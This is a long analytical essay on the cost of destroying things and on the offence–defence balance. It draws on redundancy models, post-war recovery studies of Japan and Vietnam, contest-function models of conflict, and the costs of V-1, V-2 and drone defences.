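A shared flaw has a similar effect without any attacker. Three copies in the same cellar will flood together, and three computers running the same program have the same bugs. Suppose one failure in a hundred comes from a flaw common to all three copies. All three copies of a given part then fail together about once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million, and the machine's chance of lasting the year drops from 99.99 to 99.0 percent. A fourth copy wouldn't help much, because it would have the same flaw. A copy with a different design would help, but the owner would have to pay for that design. An attacker who finds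 the flaw first may be able to break every copy with little more effort than it takes to break one.

### Burning every copy

Spares left the machine's destruction ratio unchanged because each spare cost as much as the original part. Copying a book costs much less than writing it, so its owner can add many copies at little extra cost, and an attacker has to destroy them all.

Call the cost of producing the text B, the cost of making and keeping one copy c, and the cost to an attacker of finding and destroying one copy a. With n copies in existence, the destruction ratio is

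R = na / (B + nc)

R rises above 1 once

n > B / (a − c)

as long as a is bigger than c. If destroying a copy is cheaper than making one, no number of copies will do. With very large n, the ratio approaches a/c.

The book from the earlier sections took 20,000 hours to write. At the security guard's $18.28 an hour, that is $365,600. Suppose a printed copy costs $10, a digital copy costs one cent, and the attacker spends an average of $50 on each copy. (All three figures are assumptions.)

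| Copies | Destruction ratio, printed | Destruction ratio, digital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 133 |

The ratio passes 1 at about 9,100 printed copies or 7,300 digital ones, which a moderately popular book can reach without anyone planning a defence. Each extra printed copy costs the owner $10 to make and the attacker $50 to destroy, so the exchange ratio is 0.2 and favours the owner from the first extra copy. For digital copies it is 0.0002.

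The $50 is the weakest part of this sum, because some copies are much harder to find than others. A library copy is listed in the catalogue, but one in a stranger's attic may be impossible to find at any price. Destroying most of the copies also achieves very little, since anyone with a surviving one can make more. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each copy, the chance of getting all 100 is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 percent. For 1,000 copies, it is 0.004 percent. The attacker now needs every step to succeed, just as the machine needed every part. The fire at Alexandria in Gould's example could wipe out a work only if no copy existed elsewhere.

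But these chances also assume that copies are lost independently. If one administrator's password controls 10,000 backups, somebody who steals it can delete them all. An owner who keeps 1,000 encrypted copies but only one key loses the use of every copy if the key is lost. The n in the formula should therefore count only copies that no single act can destroy together, and keeping copies far apart is one way to keep that number high.

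### What nobody can copy

The formula doesn't apply to some goods because a copy lacks what people value in the original. Someone who values a painting because Rembrandt worked on that particular canvas won't accept a replica, however exact. The owner can guard the painting but can't back it up, so destroying it still takes roughly the effort of getting past the guards and lighting a match.

Whether people belong in this group depends on what makes someone the same person over time. A hypothetical technology could record a person completely and produce a duplicate. On some views, the person survives as long as their memories and character do, so a good recording would protect them from death. On others, the duplicate would be a new person, and the recording would not have saved the one who died.

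In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that, if death is bad in itself, a digital being may die when nobody runs it any more or when someone changes it enough. A stored backup wouldn't prevent that death, though running it later might undo some of the harm. They add that if diversity matters morally, a future of almost entirely identical lives could lose nearly all its value. A million copies of one person would then be very hard to wipe out but not worth much more than one.

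Living cultures and wild species copy themselves, but slowly and only under the right conditions. A dictionary and recordings can save the words of a language but not the community that raises children in it. Scientists can freeze a bird's DNA, but its chicks would still need a habitat and the skills they would have learned from older birds. As long as a species is common, the surviving animals replace the dead ones at no cost to anyone, so killing one does almost no lasting damage. Below some population size, the survivors can no longer replace the dead, as happened with the moa, and spending money may not reverse the decline.

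### Bombed cities

War damage in the twentieth century gives some idea of how long losses last when people can rebuild. Allied bombing destroyed almost half the structures in 66 Japanese cities, 2.2 million buildings in total. It killed about 300,000 people and left 40 percent of the cities' residents homeless. Davis and Weinstein wanted to know whether the damage had permanently changed the cities' relative sizes.

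They collected the populations of 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80 percent of these cities were almost untouched by the war, so they could be compared with the rest. They measured how much of the population a city lost between 1940 and 1947 it had regained by 1960. Because cities grow and shrink for many reasons, they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the change caused by bombing. In their equation, a coefficient of 0 would mean that the loss was permanent, and −1 that the city had fully recovered.

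The estimate was −1.05. When they allowed for each city's growth before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. So the typical bombed city had regained its old place among Japanese cities within 15 to 20 years. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier growth path, though a little more slowly than the others. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) followed eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that a city typically recovered its share of the country's manufacturing too.

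Why people came back to the same places is less clear. Davis and Weinstein credit lasting advantages of location, such as a coast or a river, which bombs can't remove. But *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre became the city's main hub again within five years, and that the measured advantages of the site don't explain this. Perhaps people rebuilt the centre where it had been because they expected everyone else to do the same, in which case the survivors' shared memory of the city worked a bit like a saved plan.

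This is strong evidence that the pattern of Japanese cities was hard to destroy, but much weaker evidence about cost. Somebody had to pay for 2.2 million buildings, and as with the house in Dayton, the replacements were probably not much cheaper than the originals. The study also measures each city's share of the population, so it can't detect a loss that hit the whole country equally. In the cities that had any deaths, an average of only 1 percent of residents died, so nearly all of the people who knew how to run the factories and trams were still alive. Reconstruction money aimed at particular places accounts for less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960. But that estimate leaves out most food aid and industrial subsidies, because they went to the whole country.

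### Bombed districts in Vietnam and Laos

Vietnam was far poorer than Japan and took far more bombs. The United States dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it had dropped in the whole Second World War, and about 70 percent of the bombs dropped on Vietnam landed in a tenth of its districts. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, used American military records for 584 districts to test whether heavy damage had trapped people in poverty.

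Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead, because the air force didn't choose its targets at random. If it mostly bombed poor, remote places, they might still be poor for reasons unrelated to the bombs. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Foreign powers had settled on that line in 1954 for their own reasons, and the heaviest bombing fell near it. Distance from the border helped predict how heavily a district was bombed but had little to do with its economic prospects.

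*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* estimates that going from no bombing to the average intensity raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Vietnam's overall poverty rate was 41 percent. The paper also finds no lasting harm to consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density. Its 2023 corrigendum reports that a mapping error had placed every district about two degrees of latitude too far north. The corrected estimates differ only modestly, and the corrigendum describes the findings as largely unchanged.

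Part of the explanation is that the Vietnamese began repairing things during the bombing. Up to half a million people in the North worked on rebuilding. They replaced broken bridges with fords, pontoons and bridges hidden just under the water, moved some factories to several smaller sites, and split schools into small groups. Much of the bombing also hit forest and farmland, which can grow back on their own.

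Help from outside the damaged districts also mattered. In 1985, the more heavily bombed half of the provinces received 50 percent more state investment per person than the other half, and foreign donors later joined in. This spending may have diverted money from the less damaged districts and left them poorer than they would otherwise have been, which a comparison between districts can't detect. Miguel and Roland note that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, against $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, though they call it speculative to blame the war for the gap. They also warn that countries whose governments collapsed after a war seldom collect the data for a study like theirs, so the known cases probably make recovery look easier than it is.

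Laos didn't recover as well as Vietnam. Riano and Valencia Caicedo (2024) found in *Collateral Damage* that almost fifty years after the bombing of Laos, a one-standard-deviation increase in its intensity went with a 7.1 percent lower GDP per person. An earlier version of the paper describes the country as severely contaminated with unexploded bombs. An unexploded bomb can keep a farmer off a field for decades, and clearing it takes far more care than dropping it did. These bombs can't fully explain the difference between the two countries, since Vietnam has them too, but Vietnam's government put a great deal of labour into clearing them and rebuilding after the war.

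### Losing people and losing equipment

The Japanese and Vietnamese cases mostly tested the loss of buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared that with the loss of people. The Nazi government dismissed many German scientists, and within a few years Allied bombs hit German research facilities. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed low in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital temporarily lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations.

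This fits the recovery of Hiroshima and the other cities, where most skilled people survived the destruction of the buildings. It also suggests that a destroyer could cause lasting loss with less effort by targeting the few people who know how to do something. The loss of star scientists was especially damaging, and training a replacement takes a generation.

Equipment isn't always easy to replace, however. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study that followed scientists after fires, floods and explosions at their institutions. Those who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and their output stayed down. A lab can order a new desk the next morning, but if somebody spent ten years adjusting an instrument and kept no record of the adjustments, they have to work them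 all out again.

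## The balance between attack and defence, and how it changes with scale

Japan's cities recovered from the firebombing, but their residents would have been better off if the bombers had been stopped. Whether an attack is stopped depends on how much each side spends. The **offence–defence balance** is how much an attacker must spend to succeed against a defender who spends a given amount. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars still disagree about how to measure the balance and whether it explains anything.

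### A ratio of costs

Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with turning an old intuition into a theory in 1978. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which is the same as asking about the exchange ratio. He also asked whether the side that strikes first has an advantage once both sides have their forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that most later writers kept only the question about spending.

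In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage.

Glaser and Kaufmann's definition fixes the ratio only for what the defender has actually deployed. The ratio might be 3 for a small army and 10 for a large one, or the other way round, so it doesn't follow that $6 million would beat $2 million. An earlier definition by Sean Lynn-Jones implied that it would.

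### Too vague to use?

Jack Levy objected in 1984 that the notion of a balance between attack and defence was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis. Writers had applied it to the ease of taking territory, the qualities of particular weapons and the resources an attacker needs, among other things, and these don't always go together. The problem remains, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists further meanings, such as the extent of the damage and how easily one side can coerce the other. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

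Keir Lieber disputed the usual way of classifying weapons, in which mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. He argued that defenders also need mobility to reinforce a threatened point, and attackers need firepower to break through before reinforcements arrive. Even a fortress can help an aggressor by freeing troops to fight elsewhere. Lieber also examined Prussia's wars of 1864–1871 and Germany's decisions in 1914 and 1939, and found that leaders attacked because they expected to improve their country's position, not because of the weapons available.

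Blagden accepts much of this but thinks it would be absurd to say that the ease of attack makes no difference. He argues that the motive for war comes from politics, and that the balance between attack and defence affects whether acting on that motive looks worthwhile. He also argues that whether a weapon favours attack or defence depends on who uses it and where. The German army took France in 1940 but couldn't do the same to Britain, because the Channel was in the way.

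This reply keeps the concept usable by narrowing it. A claim about a particular attacker, target and aim can be tested, though "modern technology favours defence" is still too vague. The drawback is that nobody can work out the balance for every conflict from a list of the available inventions, even a complete one.

### Conquering and destroying

Whether an attacker aims to destroy or to conquer matters most with nuclear weapons. One warhead can wreck a city that took centuries to build, so a city's destruction ratio is tiny. But a state that can still fire its own warheads after an attack is among the hardest to conquer.

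Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, work out when conquest isn't worth it even for an attacker who is certain to win. Their model has two identical states, and the winner of a war rules both for good. They call the result the Pyrrhic victory condition. In slightly different notation, it is

c > v/2 + δ(u + a)

where all the amounts are shares of one state's yearly resources:

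- c is what the war costs the winner each year from then on;
- v is the value of whatever the two states are quarrelling over, which they split in peacetime;
- u is the value of ruling the loser's territory;
- a is the military budget, which the winner no longer needs;
- δ is how much a state cares about next year compared with this year, from 0 to 1.

The right-hand side is everything the winner gains. With invented values of 0.2 for v, 0.5 for u, 0.1 for a and 0.9 for δ, it comes to 0.64. A war in which the winner loses more than 64 percent of its resources every year is therefore worse for it than peace, however easy the war is to win. Nuclear retaliation could plausibly cause losses that large.

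Bressler and colleagues note that nuclear weapons would strongly favour offence if one side could prevent retaliation by destroying all the other's weapons in a surprise attack.

Conquerors also have a reason to hold back even without the threat of retaliation, because they want the prize intact. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invasion in which the attacker's own effort damages the territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each unit the attacker spends does 0.5 of damage. An attacker who spends 40 to win gets land now worth 80, and so gains 40 rather than 60. In the model, this damage gives the defender the stronger position.

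Someone who only wants to ruin the territory doesn't have this problem, because damage is their goal. Retaliation may not deter them either if they have nothing they mind losing, just as prison doesn't deter an arsonist who doesn't mind being locked up. So a state can be almost impossible to conquer even though everything in it is still easy to destroy.

### A formula for the attacker's chances

Economists describe conflicts with contest functions, which turn each side's spending into a chance of winning. A common one gives the attacker's chance as

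P = A<sup>m</sup> / (A<sup>m</sup> + tD<sup>m</sup>)

A is what the attacker spends and D is what the defender spends. The number t measures the defender's advantage. The contest is defence-dominant when t is above 1 and offence-dominant when it is below 1. The exponent m measures how much it helps to outspend the other side. When m is close to 0, spending hardly matters, and when m is very large, even a small lead in spending nearly guarantees a win. Bressler and colleagues use this function with m equal to 1 and a single number for the balance, which corresponds to 1/t.

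Suppose both sides spend $100 million and m is 1. If t is 3, the attacker's chance is 100/(100 + 300), or 25 percent, and it would have to spend $300 million for an even chance. If t is one third, its chance is 100/(100 + 33), or 75 percent, and it would need to spend only about $33 million for an even chance.

A defender guarding something irreplaceable will want much better odds than even. Rearranging the formula gives the spending needed to hold the attacker's chance at P:

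D/A = ((1 − P) / tP)<sup>1/m</sup>

For fixed P, t and m, this is also the exchange ratio, because D has to rise in step with A.

| Attacker's chance | Exchange ratio, t = 3 | Exchange ratio, t = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.33 | 3 |
| 10 percent | 3 | 27 |
| 1 percent | 33 | 297 |

These figures use m = 1. Even with a threefold advantage (t = 3), the defender must spend 33 times as much as the attacker to keep the attacker's chance of success down to 1 percent. A larger m lowers this ratio, to 3.2 when m = 3 and t = 3. "Defence-dominant" therefore means only that a defender with equal resources will usually win, and safety can still be expensive.

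Nobody can look up t or m for a real conflict. The formula also assumes that scale makes no difference, because P stays the same when both sides double their spending (the factor of 2<sup>m</sup> cancels). A contest function of this kind therefore can't be used to find out whether scale favours attack or defence.

### The cost of the next missile

In the 1980s, President Reagan wanted a shield against Soviet missiles, and his government made the exchange ratio part of the test for deploying one. His arms control adviser Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts the three conditions he set there for deploying missile defences: they had to be feasible, able to survive an attack on themselves, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that one more unit of defence must cost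 less than the attack it cancels.

Suppose an attacker can add a missile for $10 million and an interceptor costs $4 million. If two interceptors cancel each new missile, the defender pays $8 million and passes the test with an exchange ratio of 0.8. If it takes three, the defender pays $12 million and fails. The ratio excludes what both sides have already spent, as well as the price of the radars and research the defender needs before it can fire its first interceptor.

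An interceptor that fails the test can still be worth buying. Spending $12 million to save a city from a $10 million missile is an excellent bargain on the day of the attack. Nitze's condition concerns competition over decades, in which the other side can respond to each new interceptor by building more missiles. A defender with far more money than its rival could fail the test and still keep up.

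### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a long border wall as an example. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader can go round the end, so the wall achieves little. Doubling the budget closes the gap and makes the whole wall useful. In 1940, Germany similarly invaded France through Belgium and avoided the Maginot Line, the chain of forts along part of France's eastern border. The line stopped where it did partly because of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

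A simple model of an invasion shows why growth might help the attacker first and the defender later. The border has N points where the attacker could strike. To break through at a point, the attacker needs B times as many troops as the defender has there, and no more than M troops can usefully fight at any one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker sends M troops to as many points as it can.

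In their main example there are ten points, the attacker needs a 2:1 advantage, and one unit of troops fits at each point. Suppose both sides have x units, where x is a whole number up to 5. The attacker fills x points with one unit each. Each point has x/10 of a unit defending it, which kills twice its own number. The size of the force that gets through is therefore

x(1 − 2x/10)

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
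|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At first, the growing armies help the attacker, who can bring a full unit to a barely guarded point. But the border has only ten points, and the attacker can put at most one unit at each. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, it can stop the largest force the attacker can send to any of them, so in the model an attacker with a hundred units would do no better than one with five.

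The attacker gains at first only in the number of troops who get through. Their share of the invading army falls from the start, from 80 percent to 60 and then 40. The number is probably the better measure for an invasion, because a country has to deal with however many enemy soldiers are inside it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also tried more realistic assumptions about casualties and reinforcements, and the basic mechanism still held. A more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, shows the same pattern. The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both sides of it. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so German troops had to cover a long coast and were spread thin at the five landing beaches. But Sword Beach was already congested, so the Allies couldn't have used many more troops there. Germany could have held every likely beach more comfortably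 if both armies had been far larger, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both had been far smaller.

### Ten flaws in a program

The second model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. A program has N flaws, and each side finds them at random. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker's expected number of zero days is

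A(1 − D/N)

as long as neither has found them all. With ten flaws and equal effort, one discovery each gives the attacker 0.9 of a zero day on average. Five each gives 2.5, the highest point, and nine each brings it back to 0.9. When both sides find all ten, the attacker has none.

Searching for flaws eventually helps the defender for the same reason as filling in a border. At first, the two sides mostly know about different flaws, but once both have found nearly all of them, the attacker knows of few that the defender doesn't. If they use similar search tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender from the beginning.

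In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but somebody still has to write and install the repair. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add whenever they change the program. A defender could find most of the flaws every year and still never find them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the result assumes companies invest in defence. If only the attackers increase their spending, the later stage that favours defence never arrives.

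### Where the pattern fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern of attack gaining first and defence later:

- a defender who covers a point as fully as possible can hold it;
- with enough spending, the defender can cover every point that fully;
- at some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a point with too little cover;
- the attack fails overall if it fails at every point, and does some real harm if it succeeds at any of them.

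They think missile attacks on a ship probably break the second. Suppose A missiles approach, the ship fires D interceptors divided evenly among them, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting. The expected number of hits is

QA(1 − P)<sup>D/A</sup>

If P is 0.9 and Q is 1, ten missiles against ten interceptors give one hit on average, and 1,000 against 1,000 give 100. The number of hits therefore rises even when both sides grow by the same factor. To keep the average at one hit, the ship would need the following:

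| Missiles | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

When an attack grows from 10 missiles to 100, the ship needs 190 more interceptors to cancel the 90 extra missiles. If an interceptor costs the same as a missile, that is an exchange ratio of 2.1. The ratio rises to 3.1 when the attack grows from 100 missiles to 1,000. The ship therefore passes Nitze's test only if its interceptors are much cheaper than the missiles, and they must be cheaper still as the attack gets larger.

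A wall of interceptors thick enough to block every path would solve this, but the interceptors would get in one another's way and might hit friendly forces. Swarms of defensive drones have a better chance of forming such a wall because they can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that defence would eventually win in this case.

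Some defences work against every attack at once. A login check screens every intruder, whereas an interceptor is used up on one missile. If each barrier in a computer network stops 90 percent of intruders, independently of the others, then three barriers let through one attack in 1,000 and four let through one in 10,000. A defender facing ten times as many attacks therefore needs only one more barrier to keep the number of successful attacks the same, so the exchange ratio falls as the number of attacks rises.

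The speed of detection matters more in this setting than the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how fast defenders detect an intruder with how fast the intruder gets past each barrier. A small change in the ratio of these speeds has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow the intruder, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. But as with spare parts, the protection from each barrier multiplies only if the barriers don't share a weakness.

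### After the last invention

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which technology can shift the balance. It can create a new kind of conflict, as computers did. It can change an existing kind, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. Or it can let both sides have more of what they already use. At technological maturity, the first two have nearly stopped, because almost nothing useful is left to invent. The third can continue as long as a civilisation gains resources.

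If the four conditions hold and the defender grows rich enough to cover every point, defence should win. That would be a reason to expect destruction to become harder in the very long run. But the conditions are about particular weapons and targets, and maturity doesn't guarantee any of them.

The requirement that full cover holds a point might fail, because a weapon might exist that gets through any defence physics allows. Covering the target more thickly would then be a waste of money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that in fields where performance is close to a ceiling, defenders can't count on having a better system than the attackers, so their safety depends on whether the technology itself favours attack. Its example is protein design, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with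 a weaker model.

The number of points to defend can also grow. In the invasion model, five units of defenders keep ten points safe, but 100 points need 50 units. A civilisation that spends ten times as much on defence but also gains ten times as many weak points is no closer to covering them all.

Size makes a territory easier to defend against some threats but not others. A round country that doubles its radius has four times the area and twice the border. If its income grows in proportion to its area, it can spend twice as much on each kilometre of border. That helps against an army that has to cross the border, but missiles can land anywhere. Four times the income then has to protect four times the area, so size brings no advantage. Whether size would help a civilisation spread across many stars depends on whether attackers would have to cross its border or could strike anywhere inside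 it.

The balance also depends on M, the limit on how much force fits at one point. In the invasion model, attackers beyond this limit are useless because soldiers on a beach get in one another's way. But someone destroying a target from a distance may be able to put far more energy into one strike. If there is no practical limit, an attacker can always bring more force to a single point than the defender has there, so an evenly spread defence never becomes safe.

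So scale may give defenders an advantage at maturity. This depends on the physics of the weapons, the number of targets, and whether the defenders spend the money.

### Is stronger defence always better?

In Bressler and colleagues' model, states do best when defence has a very large advantage, because peace is then stable and they need few weapons to keep it. Between that extreme and the opposite one, the relationship is U-shaped, so making attack harder can leave states worse off before it leaves them better off.

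In the model, two identical states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. As attack becomes easier, each has to spend more on arms to deter the other. Eventually neither can afford enough arms to deter an attack, and war follows. Beyond that point, making attack even easier can leave the states better off, because they arm less for the war and it ends sooner.

They arm less because weapons make the most difference when the contest is even. In the contest function with m at 1 and spending initially equal, an attacker who spends 10 percent more raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent if t is 1. If t is one ninth, which gives attack a huge advantage, the same increase raises it only from 90 to 90.8 percent. Being the attacker then matters much more than having the bigger army. Wars are also less likely to stall, because the first operation tends to settle them.

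Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Japan, where rival warlords fought for more than a century before new weapons and better organisation let three leaders unify the country. In China, Qin Shi Huang ended the Warring States period in a nine-year campaign. They chose both cases because they fit the argument, but their paper also lists several wars that leaders expected to win quickly but that lasted for years, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

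The improvement comes from conquest, because one state absorbs the other, inherits what it had, and no longer needs an army. An attacker who destroys the other side's cities inherits much less, and if the damage is bad enough, the Pyrrhic victory condition applies and the U-shape disappears. The model is therefore no reason to welcome weapons that make destruction easier without making conquest easier. It also measures the welfare of states, so deaths in the war count only as losses to the states.

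A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises "defence-dominance" as a goal. It is aimed at people who hope to make AI and biotechnology safe mainly by speeding up defensive inventions, such as vaccines and tools for finding software flaws. The essay's main objection is that each pair of rivals has two balances between attack and defence, one for each direction of attack, and a third party may have its own, so there is no single balance to shift.

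In the essay's invented example, Countryland must spend $3 to attack Nationplace for every $1 Nationplace spends on defence, while Nationplace must spend $1 to attack Countryland for every $6 Countryland spends on defence. The essay takes the idea of a combined balance from Glaser and Kaufmann, and multiplies 3/1 by 1/6 to get 1/2. Since this is below 1, both countries do relatively better at attacking than at defending. Countryland then builds a great wall, which makes attacking Countryland as expensive as defending it. This raises the combined balance to 3, and both countries would now rather defend.

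But a third country, Stateground, has germ weapons that it never dared to use, because the disease might have spread back to its own people. The wall would keep the disease inside Countryland, so in the essay's example the balance between those two countries falls to 1/50. The geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1/4. By that measure, the wall has made the region as a whole offence-dominant.

The 1/50 figure is made up, and according to the essay, nobody knows the right way to average such numbers. Few real walls would contain an epidemic. The combined balance compares attacking only with defending, so it can't show that a country would rather start a war than leave its neighbour alone.

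The same difficulty arises with real weapons, however. A missile shield that can't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival has left after being hit first. A state with such a shield has less reason to fear retaliation, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Whether the shield serves defence or attack therefore depends on whether its owner waits to be attacked.

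## What attackers and defenders have paid in practice

A defender's built-in advantage in a real war isn't recorded anywhere, but people have occasionally added up what each side spent. These totals usually count the weapons but omit the research, the failed attacks or the value of what the defence saved. Including those can reverse the conclusion about whether attacking or defending was cheaper.

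### The flying bomb

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1s at London. The V-1, a small pilotless jet carrying about a ton of explosive, was the first cruise missile used in combat. That November a British study compared the campaign's cost to each side. *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (Werrell, 1985) gives the study's results as ratios, with Germany's spending on an estimated 8,000 launches set at 1.

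| Cost to the Allies | Multiple of Germany's cost |
|---|---|
| Damage and lost production | 1.46 |
| Bombing | 1.88 |
| Fighters | 0.30 |
| Static defences, such as guns and balloons | 0.16 |
| Total | 3.80 |

The total falls to about 3 when it includes the defence of targets on the Continent and all of Germany's costs. Either way, the V-1 appears to have cost Germany much less than it cost the Allies. But the damage alone was 1.46, which makes the destruction ratio about 0.68, far closer to 1 than the ratio for burning down an unguarded house with a match. Most of the Allied cost was for defence, and bombing accounted for 80 percent of defence spending.

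Much of that bombing achieved little. According to the official American history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Britain's Bomber Command and the US Eighth Air Force directed a fifth of their heavy-bomber sorties and over a quarter of their bombs at V-weapon targets in July and August 1944. The launch rate hardly changed, because the Germans could build simple launching ramps faster than the bombers could wreck them. But earlier raids on larger sites may have delayed the campaign until after the Normandy landings, so the 1.88 may not all have been wasted.

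The fighters, guns and balloons did much better. About a fifth of the flying bombs failed on their own, and the defenders brought down roughly half of the rest, or 40 percent of the total. This cost the defenders 0.46, an exchange ratio of about 1.15, which slightly favours the attacker. But the 40 percent that got through caused 1.46 of damage, so bringing down the same number presumably prevented about as much, roughly three times what the defenders spent.

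The defenders also improved quickly. In mid-July they moved the guns to the coast, where fighters no longer got in the way, and gave them better radar and shells that exploded when they came near a target. The guns shot down 17 percent of their targets in the first week after the move and 74 percent by the end of August. After losing its French launching ramps, Germany fired about 1,200 more V-1s from bombers over the North Sea. Of these, 66 reached London, and Werrell reports that Germany lost 77 aircraft in the air-launching operation.

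The table includes no cost for the 6,184 civilians whom V-1s killed in the London area. Its estimate of the German cost is also unreliable. Three wartime reports, apparently including this study, put the labour in a V-1 at 800 to 1,150 hours. A post-war American survey estimated 3,500 hours for the ten-thousandth V-1 and more for earlier ones. If the whole German cost were too low in that proportion, the total of 3.80 would drop to between 0.9 and 1.2, and Germany's cost advantage would disappear. Werrell suspects that the lower labour estimates are wrong, because American factories needed about 1,047 hours to build their own copy and German industry was in much worse shape by then.

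He also points out that the Allies could afford the cost and Germany couldn't. Even a cheap weapon takes materials and workers that its owner might need elsewhere. The United States planned to mass-produce its copy. According to a report in late 1944, the programme would cut production of field artillery by 25 percent and of bombs by 17 percent. The War Department scaled the plan back.

### A rocket nobody could stop

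Germany's other new missile, the V-2, was a ballistic rocket that arrived faster than sound, and no weapon of the time could shoot it down. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*, says a V-2 cost at least ten times as much as a V-1. Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s and 22,000 V-1s.

The British study can give a rough idea of whether the V-2 paid for itself. Suppose, generously, that every V-2 arrived and did as much damage as a V-1 that got through. Since only about 40 percent of V-1s got through, each V-2 launched would have done 2.5 times as much damage as each V-1 launched. At ten times the price, that comes to

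1.46 × 2.5 / 10 = 0.37

of damage for each unit of German spending. The destruction ratio is then about 2.7, so the attacker paid far more than the damage was worth. In reality many V-2s failed in flight, and investigators found that the rocket did less blast damage than the V-1. On the other hand, estimates of its price range from 3 to 96 times the price of a V-1, and at 3 times it would have slightly more than paid for itself.

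The comparison is similar for deaths. The V-2 killed about 5,000 people on the Allied side, or 1.7 per launch, and the V-1 killed about 11,000, or 0.5 per launch. The V-2 cost ten times as much, so it killed about a third as many people for the same money. In an interview published as the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 more deaths to the rocket programme, among the concentration camp prisoners whom Germany forced to work on it. Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, wrote in a despatch printed in The Gazette in 1948 that the rocket offensive had been merely harassing.

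The V-2 cost the Allies so little partly because they couldn't stop it. They could neither shoot it down nor find its mobile launchers, so, as Neufeld points out, they diverted fewer resources to trying. The exchange ratio was in effect infinite, since no amount of spending on interception would have stopped a single rocket. But a defender who can't buy a useful defence saves that money and bears only the damage. Defence against the V-1, by contrast, cost more than the damage did.

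A weapon that can't be stopped is therefore not always the one that costs defenders the most. The V-2 would have cost them more if it had been accurate or had carried a nuclear warhead. Germany also never got the later benefits of its development spending, because the United States, the Soviet Union and France took over its rocket technology after the war and built on it.

### Drones and interceptors

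Like the V-1, long-range attack drones are fairly slow, fairly cheap and available in large numbers. If a defender shoots down a $35,000 drone with a $4 million missile, the exchange ratio (the defender's spending divided by the attacker's) is 114. Both prices are round assumptions, not contract prices. No defender could sustain that ratio for long against an equally rich attacker. If the defender instead uses two small $5,000 interceptor drones for each kill, the ratio is 0.29.

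A real defence would probably use both. If cheap interceptors deal with 95 percent of the drones and the expensive missile with the other 5 percent, the average cost of a kill is

0.95 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $4,000,000 = $209,500

and the exchange ratio is 6. Nearly all of that comes from the one drone in twenty that needed the missile. The defender would gain far more by halving the number of leaks that only the missile can catch than by halving the price of the cheap interceptors.

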